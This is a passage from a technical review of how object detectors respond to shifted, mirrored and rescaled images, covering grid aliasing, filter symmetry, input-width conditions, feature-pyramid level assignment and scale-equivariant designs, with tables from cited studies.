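The closest test comes from a user of Ultralytics' detection software, in the forum thread *Periodic confidence oscillations under 1px circular vertical shifts in YOLOv8 and RT-DETR*. The user took images with a single defect covering about 1% to 4% of the area and shifted them vertically one pixel at a time, wrapping the rows that left one edge around to the other. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, almost never lost the defect, but their confidence rose and fell in a pattern that repeated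 every 32 pixels at the network's input. YOLO11 and YOLO26 behaved the same way. Since YOLO26 can run without NMS, NMS is unlikely to be the main cause.

The coarsest grid in the standard YOLO models has a stride of 32, so a 32-pixel shift moves the image by a whole number of cells on every grid. The user tested this explanation by changing YOLOv8. Removing only the coarsest grid's predictions left the period at 32 pixels, because the finer grids still received features from that grid. Removing the whole stride-32 stage reduced the period to 16 pixels.

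Resizing changed the period as expected. For a photograph of 1700 by 1200 pixels, the user found a period of 85 pixels with YOLOv8 and 60 with RT-DETR. YOLOv8's software shrinks the longer side from 1700 to 640 pixels and keeps the proportions, so 32 pixels at the input correspond to 85 in the photograph. RT-DETR's software shrinks the height from 1200 to 640 pixels separately from the width, so 32 pixels of height at the input correspond to 60 in the photograph.

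These results support the aliasing explanation for current detectors, but they don't show how large the effect is. The user rescaled the confidence curves before comparing them, which preserves the pattern of rises and falls but removes their size. The test also tracked confidence rather than the position of the box. A small change in confidence matters only if it moves the score across a cut-off or changes which box the detector keeps.

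In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) benchmarked modern detectors, but they moved a single object within its scene rather than shifting the whole image. They cut the object out, filled the hole with artificial background and pasted the object elsewhere in the same photograph. They used 1,355 COCO images in which the object could move by 40% of the image size in at least one direction.

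| Detector | AP50 after moving the object, relative to before | Change in number of missed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.89 | +40.7% |
| RF-DETR | 0.93 | +12.0% |
| Deformable DETR | 0.93 | +8.9% |
| D-FINE | 0.95 | +20.7% |
| YOLO26M | 1.02 | −0.2% |

The last column shows relative changes, so if Faster R-CNN had missed ten objects before, it would miss about 14 afterwards. (The paper's summary gives the average change as −16.4%, but the five values average +16.4%.) The effect is smaller if low-confidence boxes count. The share of objects with at least one reasonably placed box, even one with very low confidence, fell by 0.9% on average and by 2.5% for small objects.

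Faster R-CNN did worst and YOLO26M's results hardly changed, which is encouraging for newer designs. But a perfectly equivariant detector could fail this test, because moving a cup from a table to the sky changes its surroundings. A detector whose boxes are several pixels off could also pass, since such errors need not lower AP50.

### Vision-language models

Some vision-language models can write out a box's coordinates as text. *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (2026) uses the box relation to train such a model, comparing the boxes it gives for the same request on an image and on a geometrically transformed copy. The coordinates run from 0 to 1000 whatever the size of the image. On a 1280-pixel-wide photograph, one horizontal unit is 1.28 pixels, so a model that answers in whole numbers cannot follow a one-pixel shift exactly. A fair test would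 need larger shifts or a tolerance of at least one unit.

Position can greatly affect these models' results in other tasks. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, which reads text from images in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The experiment shrank each page by 16 pixels, placed it on a canvas of the original size and moved it in steps of two pixels. Under conditions where the reading errors fluctuated, nearly every badly read sample had at least one position with an error below 0.05. The paper attributes the bad readings to patch borders cutting through characters. Under harder conditions, the errors stayed high at every position. Like the best AP50 in Manfredi and Wang's test, the low errors come from the best of the shifts tried, so they don't show how often an ordinary shift would help.

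*CIVET* (2025) tested much larger changes of position by placing objects in a nine-by-nine grid and asking models about them. Molmo, one of the models, named the colour correctly 98% of the time, but its accuracy on both colour and shape was lowest when the object was in the top right corner.

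## Does a mirrored image give mirrored boxes?

On an ideal grid, convolution guarantees that features move with a shifted image, but it gives no such guarantee for flips. Flipping an image reliably mirrors a detector's boxes only if the filters have the right symmetry and the layers sample the mirrored image at the mirrored points. Training on flipped images encourages this symmetry. Whether the sampling points match depends on the image's width, and in many common networks they don't match at the usual input size.

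### Filters and their mirror twins

The filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gets the signs wrong on the mirrored row 0, 0, 9, 5, 0, 0. A second filter that subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour gives the correct mirrored output, 0, −9, 4, 5, 0. In a layer with both filters, mirroring the image therefore mirrors the two feature maps and swaps their order.

Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, write the general condition as

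τ(ψ) = P₁ψP₀

Here ψ stands for all the filters in a layer, τ mirrors each of them, and P₀ and P₁ reorder the layer's input and output maps. In other words, mirroring every filter must give back the same set of filters in a different order. A left-right symmetric filter can be paired with itself, but any other filter needs its mirror image in the same layer. In later layers, the mirrored filter must also take the input maps in their swapped order.

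With ReLU, a filter with the weights −1, 0, 1 needs the mirrored twin 1, 0, −1, even though mirroring only reverses its sign. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so after a flip it keeps the edges it previously removed. In *Flopping for FLOPs*, Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025) avoid the twin by changing the nonlinearity. They pair each symmetric map a with an antisymmetric map b, apply the nonlinearity to (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and then convert back. A flip reverses the sign of b, which only swaps the two expressions.

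The head needs its own symmetry because it outputs positions. *Consisaug* (2024), which trains a detector of polyps in endoscopy images, states that under a left-right flip the horizontal offset changes sign, while the vertical offset, width and height stay the same. In the earlier example, the car's centre is two pixels left of its anchor, so t_x is −2/64. In the mirrored photograph, the centre is two pixels right of the mirrored anchor, so t_x should be +2/64. An FCOS-style head instead has to swap its left and right distances. A grid point 28 pixels from the left edge of the box and 32 from the right ends up 32 from the left and 28 from the right.

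### What flipped training images achieve

Ordinary training flips images at random, and Bökman and Kahl give a reason why this should push filters towards mirrored pairs. Suppose two networks start with the same weights, except that every filter in the second is mirrored. With random flips, the second network is just as likely to receive the mirror image of everything the first receives, so it would then end up as the first network's mirror image. Training is therefore equally likely to produce a network or its mirror image, but a single network can still treat left and right differently.

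Bökman and Kahl trained small classifiers and compared the class scores for an image and its flipped copy. They divided the size of the difference by the average size of the two sets of scores, so 0 means identical scores.

| Training of the classifier | Accuracy | Difference after a flip |
|---|---|---|
| No flipped images | 87.9% | 0.41 |
| Flipped images | 90.1% | 0.28 |
| Flipped images and a penalty for disagreement | 89.2% | 0.06 |
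| Symmetry built into every layer | 89.9% | About 0.000001 |

Training on flipped images removed only about a third of the difference. The usual training objective rewards the correct label on both images, but a network can give both the same label with quite different scores. Greater accuracy does not necessarily reduce the difference. Of two publicly available ResNet-50 classifiers, the one with 76.1% accuracy had a difference of 0.23 and the one with 80.3% had 0.28.

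The filters come close to forming pairs. Bökman and Kahl mirrored all the filters of each ResNet-50, reordered them to match the originals as well as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. This lowered accuracy by 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20 points in earlier work that merged two separately trained networks. Similar scores are not enough for a detector's head, though, because an imperfect pair can also change the computed position of a box edge.

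### Why one column of pixels matters

Perfectly paired filters are not enough if the layers skip positions. In a row of W pixels numbered from 0, a flip sends position i to W − 1 − i. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps the even positions:

| Width | Positions kept | Where a flip sends them |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 6, 4, 2, 0 |
| 8 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 7, 5, 3, 1 |

Mirroring a row of width W moves the value at a kept position 2j to W − 1 − 2j, which is even only if W is odd. With a width of 8, the layer therefore keeps exactly the values in the mirrored row that it discards from the original. For example, it discards a single bright pixel at position 3 of the original row but keeps it in the mirrored row, where it is at position 4.

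Each further stride-2 layer also needs an odd width, so a backbone with five of them needs an input width of 32a + 1. Alsallakh and colleagues derived the same rule for even padding. The rules match because padding is even when the last filter window ends as far from the right edge as the first one starts from the left, which also makes the windows symmetric.

The rule changes with the size of the filter. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, give the general condition for an input of width i (including any padding), a filter k values wide and a stride of s:

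(i − k) mod s = 0

A flip moves the window that starts at sx and ends at sx + k − 1 so that it starts at i − k − sx. The layer has a window there only if i − k − sx is a multiple of s. For VGG's unpadded pooling windows, which are two values wide, this means the width i must be even instead.

In a vision transformer, the filter that converts patches into tokens is as wide as its stride, so the image width must be a multiple of the patch width for the patches to line up after a flip. Patches 16 pixels wide meet this condition for image widths of 224 and 1280. The position encoding can still break the symmetry. To prevent this, Bökman and colleagues made half of the encoding's channels symmetric about the middle of the image and the other half antisymmetric.

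A width of 1280 is one pixel short of what a ResNet backbone needs for its stride-32 grid to mirror onto itself. The grid points are centred on pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on, and a flip sends them to 1279, 1247 and 1215, each one pixel short of a multiple of 32. Even with perfect filter pairs, the grid's output for the flipped photograph would therefore be the mirror image of its output for a copy of the original shifted by one pixel. Manfredi and Wang's results suggest that such a shift is enough to change which objects a detector finds. The relevant width is that of the network's input, after any resizing or padding.

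Bökman and Kahl tested the rule by training ResNet-50 on images 225 pixels wide instead of 224. With ordinary flipped training images, the extra pixel reduced the difference in scores from 0.228 to 0.162. With the added penalty for disagreement, it reduced the difference about thirtyfold, from 0.0695 to 0.00235. So once training had made the filters nearly symmetric, the sampling grid caused almost all of the remaining difference.

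Networks can also learn to exploit a mismatched grid. Edixhoven and colleagues studied 90-degree rotations, which are subject to the same condition on square images. They trained a network whose filters came in all four orientations to distinguish an image from its rotated copy. It did this perfectly at 32 by 32 pixels but could not do it at all at 33 by 33. In a larger network trained only to classify photographs, the mismatch in the last stage grew during training, although the task did not require it.

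Even with the right input width, a detector such as RetinaNet, which passes information from coarse grids back to finer ones, may not give mirrored boxes. A common way to enlarge a grid is to repeat each value. If a five-point grid has shrunk to the three values a, b, c, repeating them gives one value too many, and dropping the last leaves a, a, b, b, c. Enlarging the mirrored values c, b, a in the same way gives c, c, b, b, a, but the mirror image of the first result is c, b, b, a, a. Interpolating halfway between neighbours would avoid this asymmetry.

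### Equal accuracy, different answers

Yang and Patras (2015), in *Mirror, mirror on the wall, tell me, is the error small?*, made the first systematic measurement of mirror consistency. They tested two methods that locate body joints and four that locate facial landmarks, but no box detectors. These methods predate the deep networks that now dominate the field, and their training included mirrored images.

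Yang and Patras ran each method on an image and its mirror image, moved the second set of points back, and measured how far apart the two sets were. For K points, the mirror error is

e = (1/K) Σ ‖x_k − x′_k‖

where x_k is the position of point k in the original image and x′_k is its position from the mirrored image after the tester has moved it back. The names of the points also have to swap, because the left wrist in the mirrored image is the right wrist in the original. Dividing the error by the size of the body or face makes large and small people comparable. Like the box relations, the calculation needs no labels.

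Average accuracy did not reveal a problem. The table shows the percentage of joints that each method placed within a set distance of the true position, which was 20% of body size for the Buffy images and 10% for the others.

| Method | Test images | Original | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible Mixtures of Parts | Buffy, 205 images | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| Flexible Mixtures of Parts | Parse, 276 images | 73.1% | 72.8% |
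| Flexible Mixtures of Parts | Leeds Sport, 1,000 images | 55.6% | 56.0% |
| Latent Tree Models | Leeds Sport, 1,000 images | 61.6% | 61.4% |

The two percentages differed by at most about one point, even for individual joints. But on the Leeds Sport images, the two positions for a wrist were on average about 18% of body size apart with the first method and 20% with the second. For a person 200 pixels tall, 20% is 40 pixels. If two positions are 40 pixels apart, at least one is 20 pixels or more from the true wrist, too far to count as correct.

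As with shifted images, the averages can hide this because they measure how many answers are right, not which ones. Latent Tree Models located 41.1% of wrists correctly in the original images and 40.7% in the mirrored ones. Those could be almost entirely the same wrists, or completely different ones, in which case the method would be right in one image and wrong in the other for nearly 82% of wrists.

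Wrists were also the hardest joints to locate, and the mirror error was generally larger where the true error was larger. Across images, the correlation between the two errors was about 0.6 on the two smaller pose sets and 0.7 on Leeds Sport. For the four face methods, tested on 689 faces, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.74. A correlation of 0.7 means that one error accounts for about half of the variation in the other, so the mirror error is a useful warning but a poor substitute for labels. It cannot detect a mistake that is repeated in mirrored form, such as a box that is ten pixels too wide on both sides in both images.

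For each method, Yang and Patras picked the 150 faces with the largest mirror error. More than 70% of these were also among the 150 with the largest true error, compared with 22% for a random choice. They also used the mirror error to decide when one face method should restart from new initial guesses. At a setting that caught 63% of the failures, 65% of the faces it flagged were real failures. The method's existing check caught the same share of failures, but only 25% of the faces it flagged were real failures. Nobody seems to have measured whether mirror error correlates as strongly with true error for the boxes of a modern detector.

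Comparing whole distributions, like comparing averages, can hide changes in individual images. In *KS(conf)*, Sun and Lampert (2018) ran five image classifiers, including a ResNet-50, on 100,000 images and on flipped copies. They found no detectable change in the distribution of confidence scores and concluded that the networks were invariant to horizontal flips. But if one image's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and another's rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the distribution stays the same. Bökman and Kahl compared each image with its flipped copy, and the ResNet-50 classifiers they tested gave clearly different scores.

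### Face boxes and rounding errors

In *Reflection Invariance*, Henderson and Izquierdo (2018) gave Microsoft's How-Old.net, a website that guessed people's ages, a photograph of Alan Turing and one of Prince Charles, along with mirrored copies. The face box was smaller in both mirrored images, by five pixels in width and height for Turing and by one pixel for Charles, and the guessed ages were lower too. For a box 100 pixels square, a five-pixel reduction in both width and height would limit the IoU to about 0.90. These examples show that the effect can occur in a working product, but two photographs are too few to show how common it is.

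Henderson and Izquierdo also found that limited numerical precision can cause asymmetry, even without learned filters. They blurred images with a perfectly symmetric filter in OpenCV, an image-processing library. With 32-bit numbers, blurring a flipped image often gave a slightly different result from flipping a blurred one, but the results were identical for all their test images when they used 64-bit numbers.

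The difference comes from rounding, which depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. From right to left, it first gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. Flipping an image reverses the order of its pixels, so a program that always adds from left to right can round differently.

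Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are unlikely to move a box edge by five pixels directly, but they could change which of two boxes with nearly equal scores survives NMS. Many detectors use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers to save time, which makes the rounding coarser. A test that requires exactly equal numbers would therefore find violations even in a detector with perfect filter pairs and the right image width.

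### Flip tests on object detectors

Spieker and Gotlieb included flips in their test of an SSD detector with a ResNet-50 backbone. They applied seven changes to 5,000 COCO images: blurring, converting to greyscale, inverting the colours, rotating, shearing, and flipping left to right or upside down. An image failed if the detector's average precision on it dropped by more than 0.05, measured against hand-drawn boxes transformed to match the image.

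Left-right flips, blurring and greyscale caused the fewest failures. The other four changes each caused failures on more than 70% of images. The pattern was similar for a small image classifier, where a left-right flip led to a wrong label for 3.1% of images and an upside-down flip for 51.1%. Spieker and Gotlieb attribute the low rate for left-right flips to the training data, which contains objects facing both ways.

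This is the best evidence that an ordinary detector copes fairly well with mirror images, but the criterion doesn't test much of what the box relation covers. It excludes images on which the detector does better after the flip, although the boxes disagree there too. It can also miss cases where one error replaces another. If the detector finds only car A in the original and only car B in the mirrored copy, the average precision can be the same for both images. Comparing the two sets of boxes directly would show two violations.

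The study mainly aimed to build a tester that learns which changes to a given image are most likely to expose faults in the detector. Such a tester will tend to use left-right flips rarely because they cause few failures. But a flip failure is unusually informative, since the mirrored image keeps all the original detail and usually still looks like an ordinary photograph. An image with inverted colours does not look like one, so a failure on it may only show that the detector never trained on such images.

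Few other studies seem to have measured how well modern detectors' boxes follow a flip, whether on driving images or others. Even *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, which describes its method as the first metamorphic testing technique for object detectors, does not mirror the scene. One reason for the gap may be that flipped training images are so common that developers consider the problem solved.

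The missing test would need only unlabelled footage and a decision on whether mirrored traffic is a fair case. For a ResNet-based detector with a coarsest stride of 32, a tester could crop each frame once to 1,248 columns and once to 1,249, switch off resizing and extra padding, and compare the boxes before and after a flip at each width. Only 1,249 has the form 32a + 1, so better agreement at that width would suggest that the sampling grid causes some of the disagreement. Disagreement that remained at both widths would suggest that the cause is the filters or the way the detector enlarges its coarse grids.

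## Do boxes scale with the image?

An ordinary detector's boxes are not guaranteed to scale with the image for any resizing factor other than 1, whatever the size of the image. By contrast, a network's features follow the image exactly for some shifts, and also for flips if the filters and image width are right.

Kumar, Brazil and colleagues (2022) point out in *DEVIANT* that scaling is harder to build into a network than rotation because it has no limit and never returns to its starting point. A layer needs only two copies of each filter to handle flips, or four to handle quarter turns, because two flips or four quarter turns restore the image. But repeated doubling keeps producing new sizes, and each would need another copy of every filter.

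### The same filter on a larger car

A filter covers a fixed number of pixels, usually three by three, however large the car is. To find out what this does to the output, treat a row of the image as a continuous function f and enlarge it by a factor s, so that its value at y is f(y/s). Substituting z = y/s in the convolution gives

∫ f(y/s) ψ(y − x) dy = s ∫ f(z) ψ(s(z − x/s)) dz

The integral on the right is the output, at position x/s, of a filter with the same pattern as ψ but 1/s of its width. Filtering an image at twice the size is therefore like filtering the original with a filter half as wide. An ordinary network has that narrower filter only if it learned one in training.

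A deeper layer can partly compensate for a change in scale. A car 60 pixels wide spans 7.5 points of a grid with a stride of 8. At twice the size, it spans 15 points of that grid but 7.5 points of the next one, which has a stride of 16. A three-by-three filter on the coarser grid therefore covers the same part of the enlarged car as a filter on the finer grid covered of the original. But the two filters have different weights, and the features that reach the second one have passed through more layers. The boxes scale correctly only if training has made both filters respond alike.

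### Moving to another level

Before detectors relied on deeper layers, many ran on an image pyramid, a set of copies of the image at different sizes. Lin, Dollár and colleagues explain in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection* (2016) that changing an object's size moves it to another copy in the pyramid. If neighbouring copies differ by a factor of two, doubling the photograph's size moves a car in it to the next smaller copy, where the network receives nearly the same pixels as before. But running a network on every copy is slow, and one older detector needed ten copies per doubling for good results.

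Lin and colleagues replaced the copies with the grids that a backbone computes anyway, and added information from the coarser grids to the finer ones. This feature pyramid has levels P2 to P5, with strides of 4, 8, 16 and 32. When Faster R-CNN uses it, the second module takes the features for each proposed box from a single level, P_k:

k = ⌊4 + log₂(√(wh) / 224)⌋

Here w and h are the box's width and height at the network's input, the brackets mean rounding down, and 224 is the usual image width in classifier training. Boxes too small or too large for the available levels go to the nearest one.

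| Box size, √(wh) | Level | Stride | Box size in grid points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 112 pixels | P2 | 4 | Under 28 |
| 112 to 224 pixels | P3 | 8 | 14 to 28 |
| 224 to 448 pixels | P4 | 16 | 14 to 28 |
| 448 pixels or more | P5 | 32 | 14 or more |

Doubling the size of a 150-pixel object moves it from P3 to P4 and leaves its size in grid points unchanged. The second module uses the same weights at every level, so it applies the same computation to both. But the features at the two levels come from different layers, so the feature pyramid only approximates an image pyramid.

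For small objects, the rule doesn't compensate at all. The 60-by-40 car has a size of 49 pixels, and 98 after doubling. The rule assigns both sizes to P2, so the car grows from about 12 grid points to 24.

A tiny enlargement can also change the level. Suppose a nearer car has a box of 130 by 95 pixels. Its size is 111.1, and the formula gives ⌊2.99⌋ = 2. If the image grows by 2%, the size becomes 113.4 and the formula gives ⌊3.02⌋ = 3. The car is less than three pixels wider, but its features now come from P3, where it spans about 17 by 12 points, instead of P2, where it spanned about 33 by 24. The module condenses either region into seven by seven values, so the car still fills the same space in the module's output.

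*C-DiffDet+* (2025), a car-damage detector, still assigns its boxes to levels with the same 224-pixel formula. *Feedback RoI Features Improve Aerial Object Detection* (2023) removes the rounding and mixes features from all levels, weighted by a bell curve centered on the unrounded value of k. With a standard deviation of 1, the 2% enlargement of the car above would change the weight of P2 relative to P3 only from 0.61 to 0.60. The method is meant to use more of the available information, but it would also remove the jump.

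### A ladder of anchor sizes

The first module has a similar problem with its anchors. Lin and colleagues give each level anchors of one size, doubling at each level from 32 pixels on P2 to 512 pixels on an extra level, P6. During training, an anchor is positive if its IoU with a true box is above 0.7, or if no other anchor overlaps that box more.

When perfectly centred, a 45-pixel square object fits the 32-pixel and 64-pixel anchors almost equally well, with IoUs of 0.51 and 0.49. If the object grows to 46 pixels, the larger anchor fits better. The width correction t_w then has to change from log(45/32) = 0.34, which enlarges the smaller anchor by 41%, to log(46/64) = −0.33, which shrinks the larger one by 28%. The detector also has to predict the new correction using features from a different grid.

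A square box between 39 and 53 pixels wide doesn't reach an IoU of 0.7 with any square anchor in this set, even when centred on the anchor. *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection* (Singh and Davis, 2017) reports that, for a detector with the same five sizes and three shapes on a single grid, only 30% of the true boxes in COCO had an anchor with an IoU above 0.7, and 58% had one above 0.5. FCOS has no anchor boxes, but it still uses an object's size to choose the grid.

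### Shrinking and enlarging

Shrinking a row of pixels by averaging them in pairs turns 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 0 into 4.5, 9, 4.5. The row 4.5, 4.5, 9, 9, 4.5, 4.5 gives the same result. The first row could be a bright object four pixels wide, and the second an object six pixels wide with dim edges. A detector cannot distinguish them after shrinking, so it must return the same box for both, and at least one box will be wrong. Enlarging an image by repeating every pixel loses no information, because averaging the pairs brings back the original.

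Hu and colleagues tested both directions using Mask R-CNN with five kinds of backbone. The backbones shared the same overall architecture and differed only in the operation that combines features from different positions. The AP values below are for the versions with about 30 million parameters, tested on COCO images at their usual size.

| Operation | Design it comes from | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution with fixed sampling points | ConvNeXt | 44.3 |
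| Deformable convolution | InternImage | 47.2 |
| Attention in shifted windows | Swin | 44.3 |
| Attention in windows with overlapping margins | HaloNet | 46.9 |
| Attention over a reduced copy of the whole grid | PVT | 44.2 |

Hu and colleagues tested the consistency of five backbones on images scaled from a quarter of their original size to three times that size. All five were sensitive to shrinking, and they were about equally consistent at small sizes. When the images grew, deformable convolution was best, both in consistency and in accuracy against the hand-drawn boxes. The results are plotted as curves, which show the ranking more clearly than the exact gaps.

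The score does not distinguish misplaced boxes from cars that have become too small to recognise. However, all five backbones gave similar results, which suggests that lost detail explains much of the drop under shrinking. Enlarging an image removes no detail, so disagreement after enlarging is better evidence of a fault in the detector.

The advantage of deformable convolution may come from its adjustable filter. An ordinary three-by-three filter reads nine neighbouring points, while a deformable one reads nine points whose positions a small extra layer calculates from the features. If a car doubles in size, the points can move twice as far apart. The design doesn't force them to, and Hu and colleagues note that neither convolution nor attention has scaling built in. Any consistency has to come from training. In line with this, the HaloNet backbone was about as consistent as ordinary convolution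 early in training and overtook it only in the last three epochs (passes through the training images).

### The sizes a detector learns

Singh and Davis had already studied how training affects the sizes a detector can handle. In COCO, the smallest tenth of objects measure at most 2.4% of the image's size, and the largest tenth measure at least 47%, almost 20 times as much. A typical object fills about half the length of an ImageNet photograph but only about a tenth of a COCO one, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet has been trained on much larger objects than those typical of COCO.

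One study trained the same detector in five ways and measured AP on objects smaller than 32 pixels. Every test image was enlarged to 1,400 by 2,000 pixels, about three times its original size.

| Training | AP on small objects |
|---|---|
| All objects, shorter side of the image 800 pixels | 19.6 |
| All objects, shorter side 1,400 pixels | 19.9 |
| Only objects under 80 pixels in the original, shorter side 1,400 pixels | 16.4 |
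| All objects, image size chosen at random | 19.5 |
| Several image sizes, ignoring objects that are too large or small at each | 21.4 |

Training at the test image size barely helped, which Singh and Davis attribute to the larger objects becoming too big to classify correctly. Leaving those objects out made the results worse because the detector lost about 30% of its training examples. Training at random image sizes didn't help either, since it made many objects extremely small or large.

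The last method, SNIP, trains on every object, but only at suitable sizes. It uses objects less than 80 pixels wide in the original when the image is at its largest, those between 40 and 160 pixels at the middle size, and those above 120 pixels at the smallest. The network therefore always learns from objects of roughly similar size. At test time, the detector runs on all three copies of the image and keeps only the boxes in the appropriate size range for each.

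If a detector satisfied the scaling relation, it could learn what a car looks like at one size and recognize one at any other size with enough detail. Restricting the range of sizes would then help little. The gain from 19.5 to 21.4 suggests that this 2017 detector had to learn different sizes largely separately.

In another experiment, they reduced ImageNet photographs to between 48 and 128 pixels and enlarged them again to 224, so the objects were the usual size but blurred. A classifier trained on sharp images got worse as the blur increased. Further training on blurred images recovered part of the loss, and worked better than a separate network designed for small images. Shrinking therefore does harm partly because detail is lost and partly because the original network had not learned to use the detail that remains.

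### Driving closer is not the same as enlarging the photograph

For a driving system, objects change size in the image because their distance from the camera changes. In a simple camera model, a flat surface at distance Z grows by a factor of Z/(Z − d) when the camera moves forward by d. If the back of a car is 40 metres away, its front is 44 metres away and a building is 200 metres away, then moving the camera 20 metres forward while everything else stays still makes the back of the car 2 times as large in the image, the front 1.83 times and the building 1.11 times. Because these factors differ, resizing the whole first image can't produce the second.

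Kumar and colleagues state that resizing an image is nearly the same as moving the camera when the camera moves straight ahead without turning and the surface is roughly parallel to the image. This approximation suits the back of a car in the same lane. It works less well for a car seen at an angle, and resizing can't reveal a side of the car that was hidden.

The amount of detail also differs. Doubling the width and height of the 60-by-40 car in software gives 9,600 pixels, all calculated from the original 2,400. Driving closer until the car reaches the same size in the image gives 9,600 pixels measured by the camera, which may include a readable number plate. A detector could fail the resizing test because enlarged cars look unnaturally smooth, yet follow a real car well as it approaches, or it could pass the test but have trouble when a car grows against a nearly unchanged background.

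*Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (Rahman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this second kind of change local scaling. Defining a relation for local scaling is harder because the change is not always reversible. If a car grows in the image and covers a pedestrian, the new image doesn't show where the pedestrian's box should be.

### Filters at several scales

Researchers have built networks that contain the rescaled filters from the integral above. Kumar and colleagues used one in DEVIANT, a detector that estimates the three-dimensional boxes of cars from a single photograph. Its layers work in three steps:

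1. Each filter is a weighted sum of fixed, smooth patterns. The layer has these patterns in three sizes and uses the same learned weights for all of them, so every filter exists in three sizes without any additional weights.
2. The layer applies all three versions and keeps their outputs separate. If an object grows by the ratio between two versions, the response that came from the smaller filter now comes from the larger one.
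3. A later step keeps the strongest of the three responses at each position, so a moderate change in size has little effect on it.

The three filter sizes in DEVIANT differ by steps of about 10%, so the largest is only 1.2 times the smallest. Steps of 20% gave worse results. If an object doubles in size, the response falls outside the filters' range, much as an object can move out of the frame.

The measured difference between the features of a resized image and the resized features of the original was smaller in DEVIANT than in GUP Net, the ordinary detector it is based on. The table shows AP for cars at the "moderate" difficulty of KITTI, a set of driving images, using three-dimensional boxes and a required IoU of 0.7.

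| Filters | Without resized training images | With resized training images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.15 | 15.48 |
| Three sizes | 14.77 | 16.54 |

Resizing the training images helped more than the special filters did, but combining the two worked best. On KITTI's official test set, the gain for cars was much smaller, from 14.20 to 14.46, and the score for pedestrians fell from 9.53 to 8.65. DEVIANT did better on nuScenes, a dataset it had not trained on, where its average error in distance was 1.26 metres, compared with 1.45 for GUP Net. Beyond 40 metres, the errors were 4.5 and 6.2 metres.

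These gains are in estimating distance, which is hard to do from one photograph because a small car nearby can look like a large one far away. Kumar (2025), in *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection*, calls this scale-depth ambiguity. The special filters slightly reduced accuracy for ordinary two-dimensional boxes.

Kumar and colleagues also tried using coordinates in which scaling becomes a shift. If r is a pixel's distance from the centre of the image, enlarging the image by a factor of s changes log r to log r + log s. A convolution over log r and the angle around the centre is therefore equivariant to any enlargement, apart from errors caused by the pixel grid. But it is no longer equivariant to ordinary shifts of the image, and the AP for cars fell to 6.77.

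The more recent network in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (2026) covers larger changes in size. Doubling the size of an image of several objects made the network's predicted circles around them grow roughly in proportion. This is the same scaling relation with circles instead of boxes, but the example is an illustration and doesn't show how often the relation holds.

### Bringing objects to a standard size

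A system can resize the input instead of adding filters. Suppose a small extra network outputs a resizing factor of φ for an image and φ/s for a copy enlarged by s. The detector then receives each object at the same size both times, so its boxes will match except for the effects of resampling.

Seo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Accommodation*, trained a network to choose one factor for each image. Their aim was accuracy, and they did not compare boxes between resized copies, but their results on COCO show that detectors still depend on image size after training on many sizes:

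| Choice of image size | AP |
|---|---|
| Standard detector, random size from 800 to 1,280 pixels | 45.6 |
| Standard detector, always 1,280 pixels | 47.2 |
| Standard detector, best size for each image, chosen using the true boxes | 49.0 |
| New detector, always the largest size | 47.9 |
| New detector, size chosen by the extra network | 48.5 |

A smaller copy never contains more information than a larger one, so a detector that scaled its boxes perfectly would gain nothing from using it. The score of 49.0 partly reflects luck, because the choice relies on the correct answers. The extra network has no access to those answers, so the rise from 47.9 to 48.5 doesn't reflect this luck and is a small but direct sign that the detector handles some sizes better than others.

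No single scaling factor suits both a nearby car and a distant one in the same photograph, so Akita and Ukita (2026), in *Any-scale Object Detection using Arbitrary-scaled Images*, choose factors for separate regions. Their system tries to scale every person in a street scene to 128 pixels tall, so someone 64 pixels tall needs a factor of 2. A second network enlarges the image and fills in plausible detail. With five factors from 0.5 to 2.5, AP rose from 29.2 to 32.9 overall and from 11.6 to 19.0 for small people, but hardly changed for large people.

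The added detail is a guess, and some of it resembled people. When Akita and Ukita ran the detector on the whole of each enlarged image, AP50 fell from 60.2 to 59.6. Using each enlargement factor only on the regions that needed it raised AP50 to 63.2.

Rahman and colleagues apply the same idea to features inside the network. An extra module estimates how much each part of the image has been stretched and undoes the stretching before a group of layers. If the output must include positions, the module restores the stretching after those layers. To keep the operation reversible, they allow only stretching that never folds one part of the image over another.

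The new module was tested on classification and on labelling pixels, but not on predicting boxes. In one test, the main object was cut out of ImageNet photographs, resized and pasted back onto an unchanged background. A Swin classifier was 79.6% accurate at the original size, 78.5% when the object was 1.3 times as large and 74.7% when it was 0.7 times as large. Adding the module raised these figures to 79.9%, 78.7% and 75.3%, so it recovered little of the accuracy lost to shrinking.

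## Can a detector be made to satisfy the relations?

The easiest repairs make violations smaller or rarer but don't eliminate them. Other methods make equivariance exact for certain transformations, such as a flip or a shift that wraps around the frame, but researchers have tried most of these methods only on classifiers and on networks that label every pixel.

### Blurring before values disappear

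Zhang blurs the feature grid just before a layer discards values. For the striped row 001100110011, the first step of max pooling gives the repeating pattern 0, 1, 1, 1. Blurring it with the weights ¼, ½, ¼ gives 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. Keeping every second value then leaves 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 when starting from the first value and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 when starting from the second. Without the blur, the two results would be 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1. The blurred results still differ, but by 0.25 at each point instead of by up to 1.

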